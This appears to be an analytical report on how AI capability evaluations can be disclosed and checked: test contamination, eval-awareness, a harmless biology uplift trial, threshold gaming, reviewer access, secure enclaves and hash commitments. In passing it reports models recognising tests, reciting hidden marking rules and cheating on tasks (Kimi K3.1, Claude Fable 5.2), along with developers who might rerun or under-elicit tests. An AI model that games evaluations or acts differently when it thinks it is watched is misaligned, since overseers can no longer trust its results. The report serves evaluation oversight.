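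There is better evidence that models learn the content of particular tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a task that asked for a harmony in the style of Bach without specifying how high or low each voice could go. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden marking program required. During ordinary work, the model stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, while its predecessor did so on one. A model that has learned the marking rules could easily recognise the test too, though the researchers did not measure this.

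Evaluators could estimate how much publishing tests helps models recognise them by writing new tests of the same kind and difficulty. If models recognised the new tests as often as the public ones, publication would explain little of that recognition.

Knowing what a test measures may affect a model's behaviour more than knowing that it is a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' safety decisions in tests and in real use. Surprisingly, the models did worse in the tests. Telling them that they were in a test made no significant difference, but describing its purpose changed the results substantially, and a correct description had the opposite effect to an incorrect one.

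An informal experiment seems to point the other way. In peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), adding one line to the prompt cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% of attempts to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. However, the line described the task as part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour", so it also hinted at the purpose. The results come from one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

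If knowing a test's purpose helps a model pass it, publishing a description of the test could help later models. But evaluators can hardly leave the purpose out, because readers cannot interpret a score without knowing what the test measured. Secrecy also may not restore a test's value. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it might be in a test. Hiding the evaluator's questions would have helped only if the model had learned to recognise them from published material.

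### Tasks and answers that instruct

An information hazard is true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. When an expert writes a test question about a failed experiment and supplies the correct answer, anyone with the same problem can learn from it. A recording of a model solving a whole task may serve as instructions. Even the scores can help an attacker if they show which steps most beginners fail.

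The hazard of publishing a method differs between fields. Anyone can copy and run a working attack program, but it stops working on a system once its owner fixes the flaw it exploits. Laboratory instructions require equipment and practice, but they stay useful for much longer.

Direct evidence of this harm is hard to get because researchers cannot hand out real weapon instructions and see who uses them. OpenAI and GAO therefore had to rely on judgement when they withheld questions and prompts. The usual objection to withholding such material is that much of the knowledge is already in textbooks and journals. This objection is good when a test question repeats a textbook, but weak when an expert has gathered scattered facts and removed the errors.

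### A trial with harmless tasks

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early may entrench measures that don't work, but harm may occur while governments wait for conclusive evidence. Proxy tasks can partly ease this dilemma by supplying some evidence before any harm occurs.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest published trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. Nobody taught the participants the techniques for the five tasks, which together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus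 was harmless and makes cells glow green.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, but chance could plausibly explain that difference. At almost every intermediate step, more of the AI group got that far. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

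Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. Because there were so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the chances of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have hindered people a little or more than doubled their chances. Hong and colleagues give an upper limit on the benefit, which OpenAI did not do for its GPT-4 trial.

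Because the tasks were harmless, the team could publish the aim of each task, the exact standard for success, the names of the models, the statistical plan and the analysis code. It also disclosed changes that might otherwise have raised suspicion. After the study ended, but before the analysts knew who had used AI, it lowered the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original figure because it had given participants too little material to reach that figure. The files it lists as public do not include participants' conversations with the models, which are more likely than the statistics to contain usable instructions.

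An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the ethical risks of publishing the trial and authorised publication. The board included a representative from each of two funders. One of these funders was the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, so the industry had a small say in whether a study of its products was published. The funders had no authority over the design, and the trial was registered in advance, which would have made it awkward to withhold a bad result.

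The results' implications for a real weapon are much less certain. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or set anything up. They did the tasks separately, and some were simpler than the real work. But they had only four hours a day, could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and used models that are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

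An easier task does not necessarily bias a comparison between two groups, since it is easier for both. However, AI may help more, or less, with the parts the trial left out than with the parts it included. Someone who knows a real weapons programme could judge which, but might have to keep the reasons secret. Proxy tasks make it possible to publish an experiment, but the argument connecting it to the danger may still depend on information that few people can see.

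The trial gives a rough idea of how far a beginner can get with written information. All 153 participants could search the internet, and half could also ask the best AI models of the time, but only 9 completed the central tasks. A single published answer would probably be less useful to a novice than to a trained biologist stuck on one step.

### Techniques that help a competitor

The techniques that make AI systems better are valuable and difficult to protect, because people can remember them and repeat them in conversation. In the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn that leaks could save a rival years of work. They note that from 2012 to 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer using two-year-old techniques needs about eight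 times as much computing power as the leader to get the same result.

That calculation gives the value of everything the field learned in two years, which is far more than anyone could learn from one risk assessment. Much of the progress came from research that companies and universities published themselves, including the 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Within a risk assessment, the argument applies mainly to elicitation techniques.

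Protection also has drawbacks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing information so that fewer people know the whole. At the highest of their five security levels, a company might also restrict its researchers' travel and communication. Such restrictions would make outside review and international research much harder. RAND leaves each organisation to decide whether a given level is worth the trouble. A developer that keeps its elicitation techniques in a separate document can protect them without restricting the rest of the assessment.

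### Which parts are safe to publish

Most of these hazards come from a few parts of a method. The table shows what publishing each part could do.

| Part of the method | Spoils later tests | Instructs attackers | Helps competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks and attempts, treatment of crashed runs, statistics | No | No | Very little |
| General scoring rules | Rarely | No | Very little |
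| Tasks, with their answers or marking programs | Yes | Often, if the subject is dangerous | Rarely |
| Recordings of successful attempts | Yes | Often, if the subject is dangerous | Sometimes |
| Elicitation techniques | Rarely | Sometimes | Often |
| Threshold | Sometimes | No | Very little |

An evaluator can usually publish everything listed in the first two rows in full, but needs to decide case by case about the other rows. Hong and colleagues could safely describe their tasks because they had chosen harmless ones.

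Scoring rules are safe to publish only if they are general. A model can memorise a list of everything the marking program checks in a particular task, whereas a rule such as "a crashed run counts as a failure" gives it nothing to memorise. Kimi K3.1 kept applying a hidden rule it had learned even after researchers changed the task to contradict that rule.

Publishing a threshold can do more harm than publishing the number of tasks, because a developer then knows which score to stay below. Suppose a government sets the threshold at 60%, and a model's true success rate is 63%. On 60 questions, the model has about a 27% chance of scoring below 60% by luck. A developer that knows the threshold can keep drawing new sets of 60 questions until the model scores below it, and has about a 61% chance of succeeding within three tries.

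Hiding the threshold would make this harder, but it would also stop others from judging whether 60% is sensible. A better remedy is to require the developer to report every run, because the trick works only if failed tries can be concealed. The government could also require the whole 95% range to lie below the threshold. To pass, the model would then have to solve no more than about 27 of the 60 questions, which a model with a true success rate of 63% would do less than 1% of the time.

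Neither remedy stops a developer from testing its model half-heartedly. If the testers stop trying to elicit the model's best performance once they see a score safely below 60%, every run they report will be genuine but will understate the danger. No one will notice this without examining the elicitation itself.

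## How can a method be checked without being made public?

Developers have strong commercial reasons to hide their elicitation methods, but they can let others check a method without publishing all of it. They can show different parts to different people, bring in vetted reviewers, keep only the questions private, or run the test on a computer that hides each side's secrets from the other. They can also publish later, or seal a report now so that any later change can be detected. Each option requires readers to trust something different.

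### Graded disclosure

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a four-level scheme that sorts the parts of a method by who may see them and when.

| Level | Who sees the material |
|---|---|
| L0 | Everyone |
| L1 | Everyone, apart from passages that could help someone misuse a model |
| L2 | Vetted outsiders, on agreed terms |
| L3 | Everyone, but later. For now the researchers announce only that the material exists and why they are withholding it |

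Navaie compares this to the drug industry, where companies publish trial protocols and side effects but not how to manufacture the drug. The hypothetical developer with the 60 laboratory questions might put the number of questions and attempts at L0, a sample question without the pathogen's name at L1, the other questions at L2, and its special training technique at L3.

A committee would decide what to withhold. Its members would be the study's lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study, and at least one outside expert. They would have to write down who could misuse the material, how likely and how harmful misuse would be, whether redaction or controlled access would be enough, which level they chose, and when they would reconsider. They would sign a public log that lists the kind of material withheld and the date for reconsideration. Anyone could challenge the decision, and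 a committee with at least half its members new to the case would hear the challenge.

An outsider can verify from the log who made a decision and when it is due for review, but must take the danger itself on trust. Another weakness is that lead researchers help decide whether to hide their own work. In companies, the internal safety team can even replace the outside expert when the knowledge is proprietary, though a named outsider must still review the more serious safety claims.

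Navaie has tested a rubric for scoring how well research papers meet the wider code, but not the code's disclosure levels. The trial covered eight well-known papers. A second person scored three of them and agreed with the first scorer on 83% of the marks. Navaie concludes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but in the published table three of the four groups averaged between 0.75 and 1 out of 2. The table does show zero in every group for two other requirements, full reporting and a structured account of uncertainty. Readers can find the mistake about verification because the scores are disclosed at level L0.

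Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, tie the strength of a paper's safety claims to who can see the evidence. Authors would list every safety claim in their paper and request a tier for each. If they publish the evidence, they could make the claim at full strength. If they show it only to a confidential panel, they could make a strong but qualified claim. If nobody outside may see it, they could mention the result as background but not use it to argue that a model is safe to release.

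For the middle tier, a government institute or similar body would hold the evidence on secure computers. A panel of five to seven people would read it there and publish a statement of 200 to 500 words on whether the evidence supports the claim. Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate this with an invented paper that tests a model on 2,400 dangerous prompts. The panel accepts the claim that the model is below a threshold, but publishes three reservations: the test gave the model no tools, nobody checked whether the model recognised the test, and, on a sample of answers, the AI marker disagreed with the majority of human markers about 8% of the time.

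That last reservation could change the result. If 8% of the marks in the 60-question test were wrong, about five questions would be affected. If all five were correct answers marked as failures, the developer's true result would be 38 out of 60 (63%) instead of 33 out of 60, and the model would be above the threshold. Readers could work this out from the panel's statement without seeing the questions.

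The panel would spend 40 to 60 hours on each paper, or roughly six to twelve per member. That is enough time to notice a missing check, but probably not to repeat the test. The proposal also covers only papers submitted to a conference, whereas developers usually publish their assessments in their own model reports.

### A checklist for model reports

McCaslin and colleagues wrote the STREAM standard for those reports, with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and non-profits. It has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, the test's construction and marking, elicitation, the model's performance, the human comparison, and the interpretation of the results. A report gets one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. It can still earn the point when the developer withholds a dangerous detail, provided an independent body has seen the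 detail and vouches for it in the report.

Many of the criteria cover information that could hardly help an attacker or a competitor. For example, developers should report how long their staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether the staff disagreed about them. A reader who learned that the staff had two days would have good reason to be more sceptical of the conclusions.

Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three company reports from spring 2025. Two people assessed most of the tests separately, and the companies could then object to the findings. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met no more than 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro no more than 5 of 19. The companies wrote these reports before the standard existed,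 so the scores don't show whether they would follow it. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one company, so the companies could have closed much of the gap by copying one another's practices.

None of the three reports includes an example question. Anthropic described one private test as 33 questions on biological weapons and the steps to make them. A reader can't tell from this description whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project. Reed and colleagues point out that a single example, with the dangerous parts blacked out if necessary, would show readers a good deal and leave the other 32 questions secret.

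STREAM assesses only how tests are reported. McCaslin and colleagues say that a report can meet the standard even if its tests are badly flawed, as long as it gives readers enough information to see the flaws, so someone still has to look for them. The invented developer would have to disclose that it asked 60 questions, how many times it ran them, how uncertain the score was and whether safety filters were on. But the summary checklist has no separate question about crashed or blocked runs, so the developer might meet every criterion without reporting the six questions that the model never got to answer.

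### Vetted reviewers

Reviewers who see the restricted material can look for such omissions themselves, but every person with access is a security risk. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the whole model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) cite this case in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research institute. They consulted 39 experts and rated how much each kind of access adds to each kind of risk. The table lists the risks they rated high for six kinds of access.

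| What the reviewer may do | Risks rated high |
|---|---|
| Ask the model questions | Bypassing its safeguards |
| See test data and results | Accidental exposure |
| See training data | Reconstructing the model's abilities, accidental exposure |
| Read the model's internal workings | Theft of the model, accidental exposure |
| Change the model | Tampering, bypassing safeguards, use in real attacks, access that outlasts the review |
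| Use the computers that run it | Stolen passwords, access that outlasts the review |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that changing the model is the most dangerous kind of access, and that asking it questions and seeing test results are the least dangerous overall. A reviewer of the 60-question test needs only the test data to find out how many questions there were, how many attempts the model had and what happened to the blocked runs, so security is a weak reason for refusing that check. But a reviewer who suspects that the developer didn't try hard enough to elicit the model's abilities may need to give the model extra training and test it again. Because this means changing the model, the developer has a real security reason to refuse the outside check that would be most useful.

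The developer can reduce the danger of outside access instead of refusing it. Hurel and colleagues suggest passwords that expire automatically, logs of everything a reviewer does, background checks, and workspaces from which nobody can copy files. They describe their ratings as indicative and base them on published research, known incidents and expert opinion. Google supported the project, but they argue for more outside access, so there is no obvious bias towards developers.

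The reviewer of a classified test also needs a security clearance. Executive Order 14409 puts government agencies in charge of the hacking benchmark and the tests, but a memo from FAS proposes that federally funded research centres run the tests instead. These are non-profit organisations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that already do classified work for the government. The agencies would write the benchmark, and a developer would volunteer its model and give a centre access to it. The centre would test the model on isolated computers, keep complete logs, and write a classified report. The director of the National Security Agency would read the report and decide whether the model needed special treatment.

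For each standard, the centre could report that the model "exceeds threshold", "does not exceed threshold" or is "undetermined". An honest centre would have to report "undetermined" for the invented developer's result of 33 correct answers out of 60.

The public could verify almost nothing under this proposal, because the report would be secret. It would have to trust that the centre was competent, that the agencies had written a good benchmark, and that the director had followed the evidence. The centres would not depend on AI companies for money, because their contracts restrict outside work. But they do depend on the agencies whose benchmark they would apply, and might hesitate to say it was bad. The memo estimates the cost at $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. Even the lowest first-year figure is three times CAISI's annual budget.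 The memo suggests a smaller one-year pilot if Congress or the department cannot find the money.

### Public rules and private questions

An evaluator can publish everything about a test except most of the questions. It writes a large set, picks some at random to publish, and keeps the rest secret. It also publishes the scoring rules, the number of attempts, and the scores on both the published and the secret questions. Outsiders can then criticise the rules, read the sample and run it themselves.

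The random choice matters because an evaluator that chose its own examples could publish only the best ones. McCaslin and colleagues give a report full credit only if it states whether its example is typical. In their own example, they black out the pathogen and the procedure, but readers can still see that the question requires a detailed laboratory protocol. They also state that the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty.

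Suppose the invented developer publishes 20 of its 60 questions, and a university tests the model on them. The model solves 11, or 55%, the same share the developer reported for the whole test. This is weak confirmation because the 95% range for 11 out of 20 runs from about 32% to 77%, so the university could catch a large error in the reported score but not a modest one.

The published questions are mainly useful for detecting contamination. Suppose the developer's next model solves 18 of the 20 public questions but only 22 of the 40 private ones. If publication had made no difference, a random split of the questions would produce a gap this large in favour of the public ones less than 1% of the time. The developer should then ignore the public score of 90% and use the private score of 55%.

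Readers still have to trust that the private questions are sensible and that someone marked the answers correctly. An outside evaluator also has trouble keeping its questions private, because testing a commercial model in the ordinary way sends every question to the developer's computers.

### Computers that keep both sides' secrets

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that most proposals for secure testing protect the developer's model but neglect the evaluator's questions. One proposal would require the developer to read and approve all the evaluator's code before it ran.

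A secure enclave can protect both. This is a part of a computer chip that keeps its data encrypted in memory, so that even the people who operate the computer cannot read it. A test in an enclave goes roughly as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the program that will run the test and on what it may reveal at the end.
2. The chip issues a certificate that identifies the program it has loaded, and both sides check it.
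3. The developer sends its model and the evaluator sends its questions, both encrypted. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
4. The program puts the questions to the model, marks the answers and releases only what the two sides agreed.

Mathematicians have also developed ways to calculate with data without decrypting it. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) reviews several techniques and considers enclaves the most promising, but says nobody yet knew whether they could handle models with billions of parameters (a model's adjustable numbers).

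At that time the main evidence was a small trial from 2024, described in OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, ran it with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. They used GPT-2, an old and tiny model that anyone can download, and part of a public set of biology questions, so neither side risked revealing a secret. The evaluators could also see the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), which a company would want to hide in a real test. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that the trial gave useful feedback but missed the central goal of protecting real confidential material on both sides.

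*Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports a pilot in which researchers from Google, Singapore's AI safety institute and the non-profits OpenMined, AVERI and MLCommons tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private prompts from AILuminate, a safety test. The model ran in an enclave on an Nvidia H100, a chip that many AI companies use. Google kept its model secret from the evaluators, and they kept their prompts secret from Google. The model was a real commercial product, which answers much of the doubt from 2025. But it was also one of the smaller models in its range and more than a year old, so testing a leading model would be a harder trial of the method.

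The pilot still required trust. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that users of an enclave have to trust both the company that made the chip and the cloud company that houses it, since someone with physical access might attack the hardware. Google owned both the cloud and the model in the pilot, so the evaluators relied partly on Google's own security staff to keep their prompts from Google. Using another company's cloud would fix this, but Google would then have to trust a competitor to house the hardware holding its model.

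Readers would also want to know that the model in the enclave is the one customers use. A developer could submit a weaker version and pass the test without tampering with it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding devices to AI chips that could confirm which model a test had examined without revealing the model's details. The same devices could show that a developer had run certain tests at regular intervals during training. This would require new hardware, whereas the 2026 pilot used chips already on sale.

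The strongest privacy can also hide mistakes. If the enclave releases only a score of 55%, nobody can check the answers for marking errors or see that a filter blocked six of the questions. The two sides can partly solve this by programming the enclave to report how many runs were blocked or crashed. Weak elicitation is harder to fix, because testers usually improve their prompts by reading the model's failures, which they cannot do if the answers never leave the enclave.

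NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on private evaluations and plans to use what it learns in voluntary standards. Those standards could usefully list the minimum an enclave should release: the score and the number of questions, attempts, refusals and crashes.

### Publishing later

Some secrets lose their value over time, so researchers can withhold them at first and publish them later. At Navaie's level L3, researchers immediately announce what they are withholding and why, and set a date or condition for reconsidering. Until the material is published, an outsider can verify at most that it exists. Once it is published, anyone can examine all of it, including the questions and the elicitation.

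This works well for attacks on software and for elicitation techniques, which lose their value fairly quickly, but badly for laboratory instructions, which stay useful for longer. Publishing the 60 questions would also end their use as a private test, so the developer would need new ones before releasing them.

Readers have to trust the developer to publish when the time comes. Navaie would allow release to wait until "risks reduce or mitigations exist", and a developer could argue for years that neither condition had been met. A fixed release date is better, with publication as the default and a new written reason for any extension. Navaie would let outsiders challenge a restriction that continues past its review date, but the researchers would still hold the files.

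A delayed release usually comes too late to affect the decision it concerned. The US government declassified the Skipjack cipher only after abandoning the chip that used it. An AI developer may likewise have replaced its model before anyone can check the test. But later readers have the advantage of knowing what happened. If the developer predicted in 2026 that its next two models would stay below the threshold, a reader in 2028 can compare that prediction with the results and decide how far to trust the developer's next one.

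### Sealing a report with a fingerprint

A developer that promises to publish a report later might be tempted to improve it in the meantime. A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, makes such changes detectable. It is a short code that a standard algorithm calculates from a file. The widely used algorithm SHA-256 produces a code of 64 characters from a file of any length. Changing one letter in the file changes the code completely. For example, the code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

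Nobody knows a practical way to write two different reports with the same SHA-256 code. Finding such a pair by random trial would take about 2^128 attempts. A billion computers each making a billion attempts a second would need about ten trillion years.

Suppose the invented developer finishes its test on 1 March and writes in a confidential report that the model solved 33 of 60 questions in one attempt each, that six blocked or crashed runs counted as failures, and that the threshold was 60%. The developer adds a long string of random characters to the end of the file, calculates the fingerprint of the whole file, and publishes only the fingerprint. On 1 September it publishes the file. Any reader can run SHA-256 on the file and compare the result with the published fingerprint. If someone at the company has since deleted the sentence about blocked runs or raised the threshold to 70%, the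 two fingerprints will differ.

The random characters stop readers from guessing the report early, because readers would have to guess the characters too. Without them, a reader who knew everything except the score would have only 61 possible reports to check, from 0 to 60 questions solved. A laptop could calculate the fingerprint of each in less than a second and find the match.

A matching fingerprint proves that the text is unchanged since 1 March, but not that it is true. If the staff invented the score or miscounted the blocked runs, the false report will still match its fingerprint.

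A dishonest developer could also seal three reports, with thresholds of 50%, 60% and 70%, and later open only the one it liked, or refuse to open any. A public register would make both tricks harder. Each developer would have to enter every fingerprint in it, with the model's name and an opening date, and readers would treat an unopened report as a warning.

Fingerprints are useful even for documents that never become public. A government that classifies its threshold could publish the threshold's fingerprint before testing begins. An inspector with a clearance could later confirm that officials had not moved the threshold to help a favoured company. If a developer redacts an evaluator's report, the evaluator could publish the fingerprint of the full version. A parliamentary committee that later received a confidential copy could then check that nobody had altered it.

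Navaie recommends publishing a list of fingerprints for all the main files in a study, so that an auditor a year later examines the original versions. Navaie would also have some of the most important safety claims chosen by lottery and independently checked. If the lottery picked one claim in five, an auditor would have about a 67% chance of examining at least one of a researcher's five false claims.

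### Who would find which error?

The table shows who could discover each possible weakness in the 60-question test. "Count" means the number of blocked and crashed runs.

| Arrangement | Too few questions, or only one attempt | Blocked runs counted as failures | Poor questions or wrong marks | Half-hearted elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded disclosure | Everyone | Everyone, if the report gives the count | Vetted readers | Vetted readers, in part |
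| Vetted reviewers | The reviewers | The reviewers | The reviewers | The reviewers, if they may retrain the model |
| Public rules, private questions | Everyone | Everyone, if the report gives the count | Everyone, but only in the sample | Everyone, if the rules describe it |
| Secure computing | Both sides | Both sides, if the program reports the count | The evaluator, for the questions only | Probably nobody |
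| Delayed release | Everyone, later | Everyone, later | Everyone, later | Everyone, later, in part |
| Fingerprint alone | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

A fingerprint exposes none of these errors until someone opens the report, but it stops the developer from hiding them afterwards. It is easy to add to any of the other checks.

The developer could publish a few numbers that would let anyone find the errors in the first two columns without helping an attacker. Secure computing, the most sophisticated arrangement, is no better for finding those errors than an honest paragraph in a model report. Its advantage is that an evaluator can reuse the same questions for years without the developer learning them.

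Detecting poor questions and weak elicitation requires a person with access to the details. The developer could show the material to a few reviewers before release, publish its fingerprint the same day, and set a date for publishing whatever is safe for everyone else to see by then.

### The problem of a small circle

Few people have the expertise, clearance and time to review restricted tests, and many of them have studied or worked together, so they may share an assumption that nobody outside the group would accept. Vishwarupe and colleagues concede that the pool is small and overlaps with the companies under review. They propose excluding anyone who has written a paper with the authors in the past five years or taken money from the authors' company in the past two. Such rules reduce favouritism, but people who have never met can still make the same mistake if they learned the same theory.

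The earlier example partly supports the reply that some review is better than none. In that example, 20 of every 100 assessments are flawed, and the total risk without review is 2.8%. If half of the flaws rest on assumptions that everyone in the cleared circle shares, and a cleared reviewer finds 80% of the other half, the reviewer catches eight flaws out of 20. When that reviewer finds nothing wrong with an assessment, the total risk is about 2.2%.

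More reviewers from the same circle could find at most two more flaws, and the risk would stay at about 2.0% however many of them agreed. One outsider from another field who found half of the 12 flaws that the first reviewer missed would lower it to about 1.6%. One cleared reviewer is therefore worth having, but the next person to get a clearance should come from outside that reviewer's circle. A developer could also show an outsider only the reasoning, without the dangerous details, since shared assumptions are more likely to be in the reasoning than in the wording of a question.

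Review without publication would give many safety claims their first outside check, because such checks are still rare. In a pilot survey of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. The sample is tiny and Navaie alone classified the papers. Even so, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of such papers is only 0% to 28%.

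Confidential review falls short if it replaces a public check that was possible. A developer might give the number of blocked runs to a cleared panel and then refuse to publish it because the panel had already seen it. Readers would then have to rely on the panel's assurance instead of making a simple check themselves. Confidential review also falls short if readers think the verdict covers more than it does. This could have happened with Skipjack, where the verdict covered only the cipher. A panel can guard against this by listing, alongside its verdict, what it did not examine.
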